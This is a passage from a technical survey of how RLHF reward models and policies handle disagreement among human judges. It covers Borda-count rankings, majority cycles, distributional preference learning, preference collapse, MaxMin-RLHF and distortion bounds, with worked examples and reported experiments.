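The paper proposes that researchers who claim to serve diverse preferences disclose the make-up of their groups, estimates of preferences within each group, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix of groups. Researchers can report the last two even with anonymous data. Good estimates within groups require linking each judge's answers, for example with a pseudonymous identifier. This linking also lets researchers fit personalised reward models, which have a few parameters for each user.

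### Response times and strength of preference

Recording how long each choice took can add information to a dataset, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate how strongly people, on average, prefer one response over another.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, $b$ for response A or $-b$ for response B. The evidence drifts at a speed $v$, the perceived difference in value between the responses, so larger differences lead to faster decisions. Without the decision times, the chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

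Suppose 60% of people value A more by 0.3, 40% value B more by 1, and the threshold is 3. About 52% of choices go to A, although people value B more by 0.22 on average. Choices alone don't reveal this because they record which option someone prefers, but not how strongly. A single reward model fitted to choices alone instead approaches a Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats others.

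Echenique and colleagues first estimate the threshold from the pattern of very fast responses. They then average the choices, with weights that depend on response time. They prove that the estimate converges on the true average preference even if each person answers only once. On simulated data and a real dataset of choices about the timing of rewards, their method did about as well as one given the threshold in advance. The method that used only choices stopped improving while its estimate was still biased.

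The result depends on everyone having the same threshold, which amounts to assuming that everyone has the same choice sharpness, or reliability in picking the response they value more. But a careful judge and a hasty one may take very different times over the same weak preference. Reading time is another complication, because a judge may spend two minutes on a long answer before beginning to decide. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but no standard dataset for language models yet records response times, so nobody knows how well the method would work for them. The method also estimates only an average, so a developer would still need other data to find the camps.

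### Conflicts within one person

A person can also disagree with themselves for good reasons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people with several priorities for how an automated system should decide. They identify two ways forced comparisons misrepresent such people.

Some priorities concern the system's behaviour as a whole. A voter may want a model to criticise politicians of every party equally readily. If the voter compares two responses about one senator, the better choice depends on how the model treats other politicians, which the comparison doesn't show. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can't detect the strongest priorities of this kind at all, even if the researcher suspects they exist. To learn about them, a developer has to ask people directly how the model should behave across cases.

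Other priorities apply to the same case but conflict. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either the judge's mother or a thousand strangers. In another, it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. People may be unable to answer the first question because they are painfully conflicted, and the second because they are indifferent.

Flanigan and Si simulated the effect of forcing undecided people to answer. The simulated people chose among candidates with five features, and a model estimated how much each feature mattered to them. When undecided, they flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case, depending on how people resolved their indecision.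 A developer who only wants good typical answers may therefore tolerate forced choices, but the weights learned from them should not be treated as a record of someone's values.

Letting people report indecision made learning much faster in most of the simulations. It worked better than forcing a choice even when the forced answers followed the learner's assumptions perfectly, because an undecided answer shows that the options are closely balanced. Discarding undecided answers worked worse than using them and might never lead to the right weights.

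Separate buttons for conflict and indifference barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" option may be enough for estimating weights. The distinction still matters for deciding what the model should do, because it can give either answer if a user finds them equally good, but may need to ask a question or set out both options if the user is torn.

### Evidence that people want different things

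The theory would matter little if most disagreement were noise. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that participants would see some objectionable text.

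About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. That figure exaggerates the conflict, since it counts a 4 against a 5 as disagreement. The differences between groups are more informative:

- Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did.
- Conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals for emotional awareness.
- Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants for emotional awareness and 58% higher for sensitivity.
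- People aged 51 to 60 found them 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally describes the odds of giving a higher rating, not a gap in points on the scale. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't measure τ for individuals. But random noise tends to average out over large groups, so the gaps suggest that some of the disagreement is stable. Part of this disagreement may reflect differences in how groups use a rating scale. Comparisons avoid that problem because even someone who rates everything highly has to pick one response over another. Agreement within each group was also low, so knowing someone's politics or ethnicity is a poor substitute for asking what they prefer.

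Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. The models scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberal participants rather than conservative ones, or from White participants rather than Black ones. They were about 3 points less toxic when trained on women's ratings rather than men's. The choice of raters therefore had a modest effect on the models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the outputs by a single standard, so the results don't show which version each group would prefer.

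How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only unanimous ratings. The unanimous set was much smaller, which may explain much of its poor result. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all, so the benefit may come mainly from preserving how strongly people felt, and less from keeping each person's view separate. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did, by 0.242 compared with 0.198.

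The study covers one topic in two countries and underrepresents conservatives, older people and gender minorities. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked more widely in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysing 1,500 short written answers in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions about language models.

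Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Among the people who asked for it, some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought models were suppressing. A comparison between two answers would record the same pick for all of them whenever their definitions of truthfulness favored the same answer.

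Other requests conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. Many people attached conditions, such as that the model should never sound human unless someone asks it to. A person with that condition might prefer the warmer response in one conversation and the drier one in the next without changing their mind.

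These answers show what came to mind during a survey, so they may leave out qualities people take for granted. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and two researchers who coded the same answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed. The percentages are rough, but the written answers include conditions and reasons that a choice between two responses would not record.

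### What to record

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) recommends linking each judgement to the prompt, the response, the way the judge interpreted the task and the judge's circumstances. Together with the findings above, this suggests that developers should record:

- a pseudonymous identifier for each judge, how the judge was recruited, and any background details they agree to share
- the prompt, both responses, their order on the screen, the date and the exact version of the instructions
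- every individual answer and its strength, before any averaging or voting
- "equally good" and "can't decide" as separate answers
- repeat answers for a sample of comparisons, with the time between them and whether the order changed
- the response time, along with the length of the text
- whether each response would be acceptable on its own, since a judge may be happy with both
- a short reason for the choice, including any condition such as "only if I ask for it"
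- each judge's written view of how the model should behave across many conversations

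## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

A developer can record who made each choice and still lose that information when fitting the reward model, because a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call everything else that affected the judgement "hidden context". Judges may hold different values, follow different instructions, answer differently depending on the day of the week, or make random slips. The theory therefore covers noise as well as persistent disagreement.

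In their notation, a response $y$ has the value $u(y,z)$ in hidden context $z$. In the model, the judge picks the response with the higher value in that context, or flips a coin if the two are tied. The developer sees only $p(a,b)$, the overall share of comparisons in which judges pick response $a$ over response $b$.

### Averaging over groups

Take a single pair of responses. If a share $p$ of the recorded choices go to A and the reward model predicts a share $q$, the average loss is

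$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to show that the best prediction for a mixed population is the population preference itself, in which each group's choice rate counts according to its share of the data, $\eta(u)$.

Suppose one group supplies 80% of the judgements and picks A 90% of the time, while another supplies 20% and picks A 10% of the time. The best single prediction for both groups is 74%, which is 16 percentage points too low for the large group and 64 points too high for the small one. With two groups, the error for one group is the gap between their rates multiplied by the other group's share, and collecting more of the same data doesn't shrink it.

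Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result for the reward model's parameters. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters that best fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that best fit group $u$ alone. Then

$$\lVert \phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that represent a response. $\epsilon$ is the distance between group $u$'s choice probabilities and those of a comparison group, minus the largest distance between the comparison group and any group other than $u$. The bound applies when $\epsilon$ is positive, which means that group $u$ is farther from the comparison group than any other group is. The bound grows as group $u$'s preferences become more unusual and as its share of the data falls. But a developer can't tell from a distance between parameters how much worse the responses will be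 for that group.

### Ranking by Borda count

With two responses, a reward model can match the pooled share exactly. With three or more, it usually can't, because each response has only one score to account for all its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count, which is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, the Borda count of $a$ is its average chance of winning against a response drawn at random:

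$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b), \qquad r(a)>r(b)\iff \mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score.

The proof starts from the condition for the lowest loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

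The left side is the model's predicted win rate for $a$, summed over its opponents, and the right side is the same sum for its actual win rate. At the best fit, these totals match for every response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) complete the argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Let $f(t)$ be the average of $\sigma(t-r(c))$ over all responses $c$, which is the predicted win rate of a response with score $t$. Every response's Borda count equals $f$ of its score, and $f$ always increases, so a higher count means a higher score.

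Their version also allows some responses to appear more often than others, as long as the Borda count uses the same frequencies. They trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, who studied tournament results in 1929.

### When a minority cares more

Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Consider two responses that two groups value differently:

| Group | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B |
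|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average over all users | | 0.50 | 0.60 |

B has the higher average value. But if everyone reliably picks the response they value more, A wins 80% of comparisons. The reward model fits this by making $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.8$, which gives

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

The score gap favours A, and policy training will then make A more likely.

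Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case like this one. A company builds an assistant for students applying to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else, so the reward model gives lower scores to responses that mention the grant. This helps most users a little but harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

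The result depends on how reliably people choose. Suppose instead that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness $s$, so that someone who values A more by $d$ picks it with probability $\sigma(sd)$. With $s=1$, the majority picks A about 52% of the time and the minority about 29%. A then gets 48% of all picks, slightly fewer than B. A overtakes B once $s$ exceeds about 5. Noisy choices help here because people who barely care split almost evenly between A and B, while people who care a lot still choose fairly consistently. A developer can't count on this, because they can't infer $s$ from the pooled data.

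Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by their average value from noiseless comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, its average value is 1. If B is worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other, its average value is −1. Half the population chooses B in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

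They also find that the fitted order matches the average values if people's deviations from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The college-aid case does not meet this condition, because the students who value the grant information far more than average also value the alternative far less.

Ignoring how strongly people feel has some advantages. Borda count in effect averages each person's percentile ranking of a response, so people can't gain influence by caring more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

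### How the other responses affect the ranking

It would be natural to conclude that a reward model simply sides with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues disprove this with an example in which the majority and the average value agree on every pair, and the reward model still gets the order wrong:

| Response | Value to different people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
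| Y | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The 10% who get little from Y are among the 40% who get nothing from X. X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the picks, but Y beats Z with 90%, and that large win puts Y first in the best-fitting model. The model predicts that Y will get 54% of the picks against X, although Y gets only 40%, and 76% against Z, where Y gets 90%. The two predictions add up to 130%, the same as Y's actual total, as the proof requires.

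How often Z appears in the data therefore affects the order of X and Y. If the developer draws both responses in each pair from the same source, X comes first only when Z makes up less than a quarter of the draws. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that these near-duplicates can shift a reward model's scores even when nobody's preferences have changed. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

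A fitted reward can contradict the majority order even when people compare every pair equally often, as the example shows. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds the same.

Borda count tends to favour compromises. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Each colour scores two points for a first place and one for a second. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6, because nobody ranks it last. Some developers may want that result, but Halpern and colleagues note the standard objection that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

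Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue pretend to prefer green to red, blue keeps its 6 points while green rises to 5 and red falls to 4, so blue comes out ahead. A judge who understood the system could do the same by choosing strategically between pairs of responses.

### Majority cycles

In some populations, no single score can agree with the majority on every pair. Suppose three equally large groups rank a brief, a detailed and a warm answer to the same question:

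| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Brief | Detailed | Warm |
| Two | Detailed | Warm | Brief |
| Three | Warm | Brief | Detailed |

If two-thirds of people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, two-thirds prefer the detailed answer to a warm one, and two-thirds prefer the warm answer to the brief one, the majority's preferences form a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. No set of scores can match these preferences, because the brief answer would have to score higher than the detailed one, the detailed one higher than the warm one, and the warm one higher than the brief one. A standard reward model fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, which is also what it would predict if nobody had a preference.

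Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without exact ties, a reward that agrees with every majority preference exists if and only if there are no such cycles. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

Matching the actual percentages is harder. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) expresses each preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one response's share of the picks to the other's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around any triple. In the cycle above they add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. For X, Y and Z they add up to about 2.20, although those responses have no cycle. A reward that ranks X first, Y second and Z third would agree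 with every majority, but the standard loss selects a different one because the loss also depends on how closely the reward matches the percentages.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from comparisons that no set of scores can fit at the same time. In their tests, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings, more detailed representations of the responses reduced the first kind of error and increased the second. The total was often lowest at a middle level of detail. In principle, a more detailed model could assign the same scores as a less detailed one, so the rise in total error beyond that point probably comes from how they fitted the scores. Their division still shows why a larger reward model won't make conflicting preferences compatible.

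It isn't clear how often cycles matter in practice. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly choosing what share held each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations had a cycle. They also prove that with at least three judges, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. But the proof assumes that judges draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than another. A cycle among mediocre responses may also do little harm. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats all of them and has the highest Borda count.

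Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, are more favourable to standard practice. Developers usually collect just one judgement per pair, so the data record each pair as a clear win for one response. Xiao and colleagues prove that if one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score, even if there are cycles among the others. This helps to explain why RLHF works better than the worst cases suggest. But each recorded win reflects only one person's choice, and in the 80/20 example there is a one-in-five chance that this person belongs to the minority. Reward models also generalise across similar prompts, which probably blends different judges' choices together again.

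When each pair of responses has several judgements, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote before fitting the reward model. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. This ranking reflects majority preferences but treats a 51% win the same as a 99% win, so it discards even more information about the minority.

### Distributional preference learning

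Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that reports a range of scores. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a probability distribution over scores, meant to show how its value varies with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean $m(y)$ and a standard deviation $d(y)$ for a normal distribution. The other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. For the normal version, the predicted chance that people choose $a$ over $b$ is

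$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{d(a)^2+d(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as before. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a related approach and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of it.

The output also provides a check on the whole dataset, modelled on the explained variance used in regression:

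$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(y)]+\mathbb{E}[d(y)^2]}$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means the text accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, while a low value means hidden context accounts for much of it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the check on Anthropic's public comparisons, where some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the data isn't given the question each judge was answering. In the original data, though, the models could infer it from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. Its labels agreed with the human ones only 63% of the time when both used the same goal, so the new data were noisy.

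They then fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the normal version of DPL, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower $r^2$ on the combined data showed the mixing, even though the models weren't told which goal applied to each comparison. But 0.53 came from the combined data in the normal version and from harmlessness data alone in the ten-score version, so no single threshold works for both, and developers should compare datasets using the same version.

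The researchers also tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The cautious DPL models in the table ignored the average score and ranked responses by the bottom 1% point of each distribution:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
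|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-score DPL, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score DPL, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmful responses were often more helpful in a narrow sense, so the two goals conflicted and DPL gave those responses a wide spread of scores. The improvement came from the caution, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used average scores. The researchers didn't train a policy on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a finished assistant would resist jailbreaks better.

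Comparison data alone can't determine the score distributions that DPL fits. If 80% of people choose A over B, the formula requires only that the gap between the means be about 0.84 times the combined spread, $\sqrt{d(a)^2+d(b)^2}$. A small gap with a narrow spread fits as well as a large gap with a wide one. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities, but the fitted means and spreads still depend on the assumed shape of the distributions. The formula also treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the same person judges both.

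Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the estimated spread is accurate. A wide spread can come from noise as well as from conflicting values, so a developer still needs repeat judgements to tell the two apart. The researchers recommend reading the responses with the widest spreads to find out what causes the disagreement.

### When one reward model is enough

A single reward model works well when people largely agree, because averaging their preferences then removes little except random error. Halpern and colleagues note that single-reward methods have succeeded on tasks where people largely agree.

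*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that when every hidden context ranks two options the same way, a reward model trained on unlimited pooled data ranks them that way too. This holds because the preferred option does at least as well against any third option, so its Borda count is higher. For example, if all the judges prefer the response without bomb-making instructions, pooling preserves that preference even if they disagree about tone.

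This guarantee requires a sufficiently flexible reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can reverse even a unanimous preference if it scores responses as a weighted sum of fixed features. This can happen because the same weights have to fit every comparison, and a better fit on the others can outweigh an error on the unanimous one. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but developers can test for it by checking the model on comparisons where everyone agreed.

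A single reward model can also be adequate when people disagree but have to share one response, such as a public notice or the default behaviour for users the developer knows nothing about. The developer should then make sure that each group's weight in the data matches its intended influence, and decide whether Borda count is the right average. If the aim is to maximise average value, numerical ratings are a better source than pairwise comparisons, because fitting scores to them by least squares recovers the average. That works only if a 4 from one person means about the same as a 4 from another.

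## Training one policy to serve everyone

In the 80/20 example, a reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores A above B by ln 4. Policy training turns that gap into behaviour. According to the formula for the best policy, the odds of the two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\cdot e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\cdot 4^{1/\beta}$$

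If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the odds are $4^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, A appears 80% of the time, the same as its share of the picks. With β = 0.5, it appears 94% of the time. With β = 0.1, B appears about once in a million responses, although one judge in five preferred it. Without any KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if that response won only 51% of its comparisons.

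### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that it can happen even if the reward model is perfect. A low KL weight is one cause, and an uneven reference policy is another. The table gives the share of responses that are A, for the same score gap of ln 4:

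| Share of A under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | over 99.99% |

The policy reliably matches the reward model only when β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. A large β preserves any imbalance in the reference policy, and a small β exaggerates the majority's preference.

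Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy usually gave nearly all the probability to one response in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect length is partly responsible. A model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely.

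This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it concerns exact wordings. A model could strongly favour one wording of A over one wording of B and still express the two opinions equally often overall. Xiao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that language models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability.

As a correction, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

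$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so its odds of producing A rather than B equal the reward model's odds that people prefer A to B. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based on a response's probability has this property, except versions that add terms with no effect on the solution. They want the odds to match only for prompts without a single correct answer, since a model shouldn't give the wrong answer about a drug interaction as often as people do.

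The plain version produced poor text, including some outputs that repeated one word over and over. Most strings of tokens are meaningless, and the new objective removes the penalty that kept the policy away from them. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the variety bonus only for responses to which the reference policy assigns a high enough probability, and used the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. In the Llama run, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. The variety of outputs, measured by entropy, fell. The method brings the policy closer to the reward model,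 but the results don't yet show that users would see a wider range of opinions.

Matching also reproduces any error in the reward model. If the score gap reflects who happened to supply the data, so will the policy.

### How much a minority loses

Chakraborty and colleagues measure what a shared policy costs a particular group. They imagine training a separate policy on group $u$'s own reward, and call the difference between the two policies the alignment gap:

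$$\text{gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}), \qquad F_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the group's reward, $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the policy trained on the pooled reward. For a single prompt, the gap equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$, by the same rearrangement used earlier to solve the RLHF objective.

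In the earlier example, the majority picks A 90% of the time, the minority picks it 10% of the time, and the pooled reward model predicts 74%. With an even reference policy and β = 1, the gap is about 0.10 points of reward for the majority and 1.16 for the minority. Lowering the KL weight β to 0.1 almost eliminates the majority's gap and raises the minority's to about 2.20, so it helps the group that already had most of the influence.

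The theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* gives a lower bound on the gap:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}$$

The symbols $\epsilon$, $\eta(u)$ and $D$ have the same meaning as in the bound on the reward model's parameters. $\lambda$ measures how well the features distinguish between responses, and $L$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. The proof assumes:

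- a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features
- unlimited comparison data
- a policy that gives every response a probability of at least $c$
- a positive $\epsilon$, as in the earlier bound.

The exact formula deserves little weight, because the last step of the proof squares the earlier bound on the parameters but leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared. The $1/\beta^2$ doesn't imply an unlimited loss, because a small $\beta$ also pushes $c$ towards zero. The general pattern is more reliable. Like the error in the reward model, the gap depends on how unusual a group is and how much of the data it supplies.

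Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated the problem with GPT-2 and a set of film reviews. In their simulated preference data, 80% came from a majority that always chose the more positive text, and the rest came from a minority that always chose the shorter one. After standard RLHF, the model wrote very positive text but didn't satisfy the minority's preference for concision. It could have satisfied both groups, because a review can be both short and positive, and the majority didn't care about length.

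In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of judges with opposed preferences. The first group wanted answers a primary-school child could follow, and the second wanted answers only a specialist could follow. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the other, which is below chance.

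### Training for the worst-off group

To protect minorities, Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy for whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find the groups, the developer chooses how many to look for and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each judge to the reward model that best predicts that judge's choices, refits each model to its assigned judges, and repeats. This requires an identifier that links each judge's answers, but no demographic information. Each step of policy training then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

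In the film-review test, the resulting model wrote text that was both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a larger model, using three pairs of simulated groups. The grouping algorithm sorted all the judges correctly by its fourth round. The table shows how often GPT-4, applying each group's preference, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. Each cell gives the first group's figure and then the second's:

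| What the two groups want | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert answers | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Concise or very informative answers | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report using groups of equal size for their MaxMin runs, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin's advantage there is mostly one to three percentage points, which is small for a test with 50 prompts. The effect of a single reward on a small group is clearer in the last column, where the group's members preferred the original model to the trained one. MaxMin's gains with both the friendly and the unfriendly group probably came from qualities that both liked, since one answer can't satisfy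 opposite preferences about tone.

The method depends on comparing scores between groups. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so adding five points to every score in one group's reward model may make a different group look worst off. A developer could fix the starting point by measuring each group's improvement over the reference policy. But a point of reward still may not mean the same thing for every group, since a group can appear to care more just because its members answer more consistently.

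Another difficulty is that a group with 1% of the users counts as much as one with 99%, so the result depends heavily on which groups the algorithm finds. If it finds a small group with extreme preferences, that group may determine much of the model's behaviour.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, investigate a less demanding goal than protecting minorities: whether training on comparisons serves people well on average. They assume that each person values every response somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness $s$. They then adapt a measure from voting theory:

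$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average value that any permitted policy could reach}}{\text{average value of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as if it knew everyone's values, while a distortion of 2 means users in the worst population get half the value they could have had. If a KL constraint limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the best policy used for comparison must respect the same limit.

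Some distortion is unavoidable. Take $s = 4.6$, so a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one about 1% of the time. Suppose 18.7% of people value response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values $a$ at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When $a$ is compared with another response, the minority nearly always picks $a$, but the majority picks the other response only 61% of the time because its members care little about the difference. Overall, $a$ wins half its comparisons, and so does every other response. A developer who has one comparison from each person therefore can't tell $a$ from the rest, although its average value is 2.3 times that of any other response.

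Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This bound is close to $s/2$ when choices are reliable and close to 1 when they are very noisy. At $s = 4.6$ it is about 2.34. Noisy choices help here for the same reason as in the 80/20 example. Collecting several comparisons from each person could in principle also help, by showing which choices come from the same person. But the same bound applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response. Such methods include RLHF and most voting rules that researchers recommend.

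### Nash learning from human feedback

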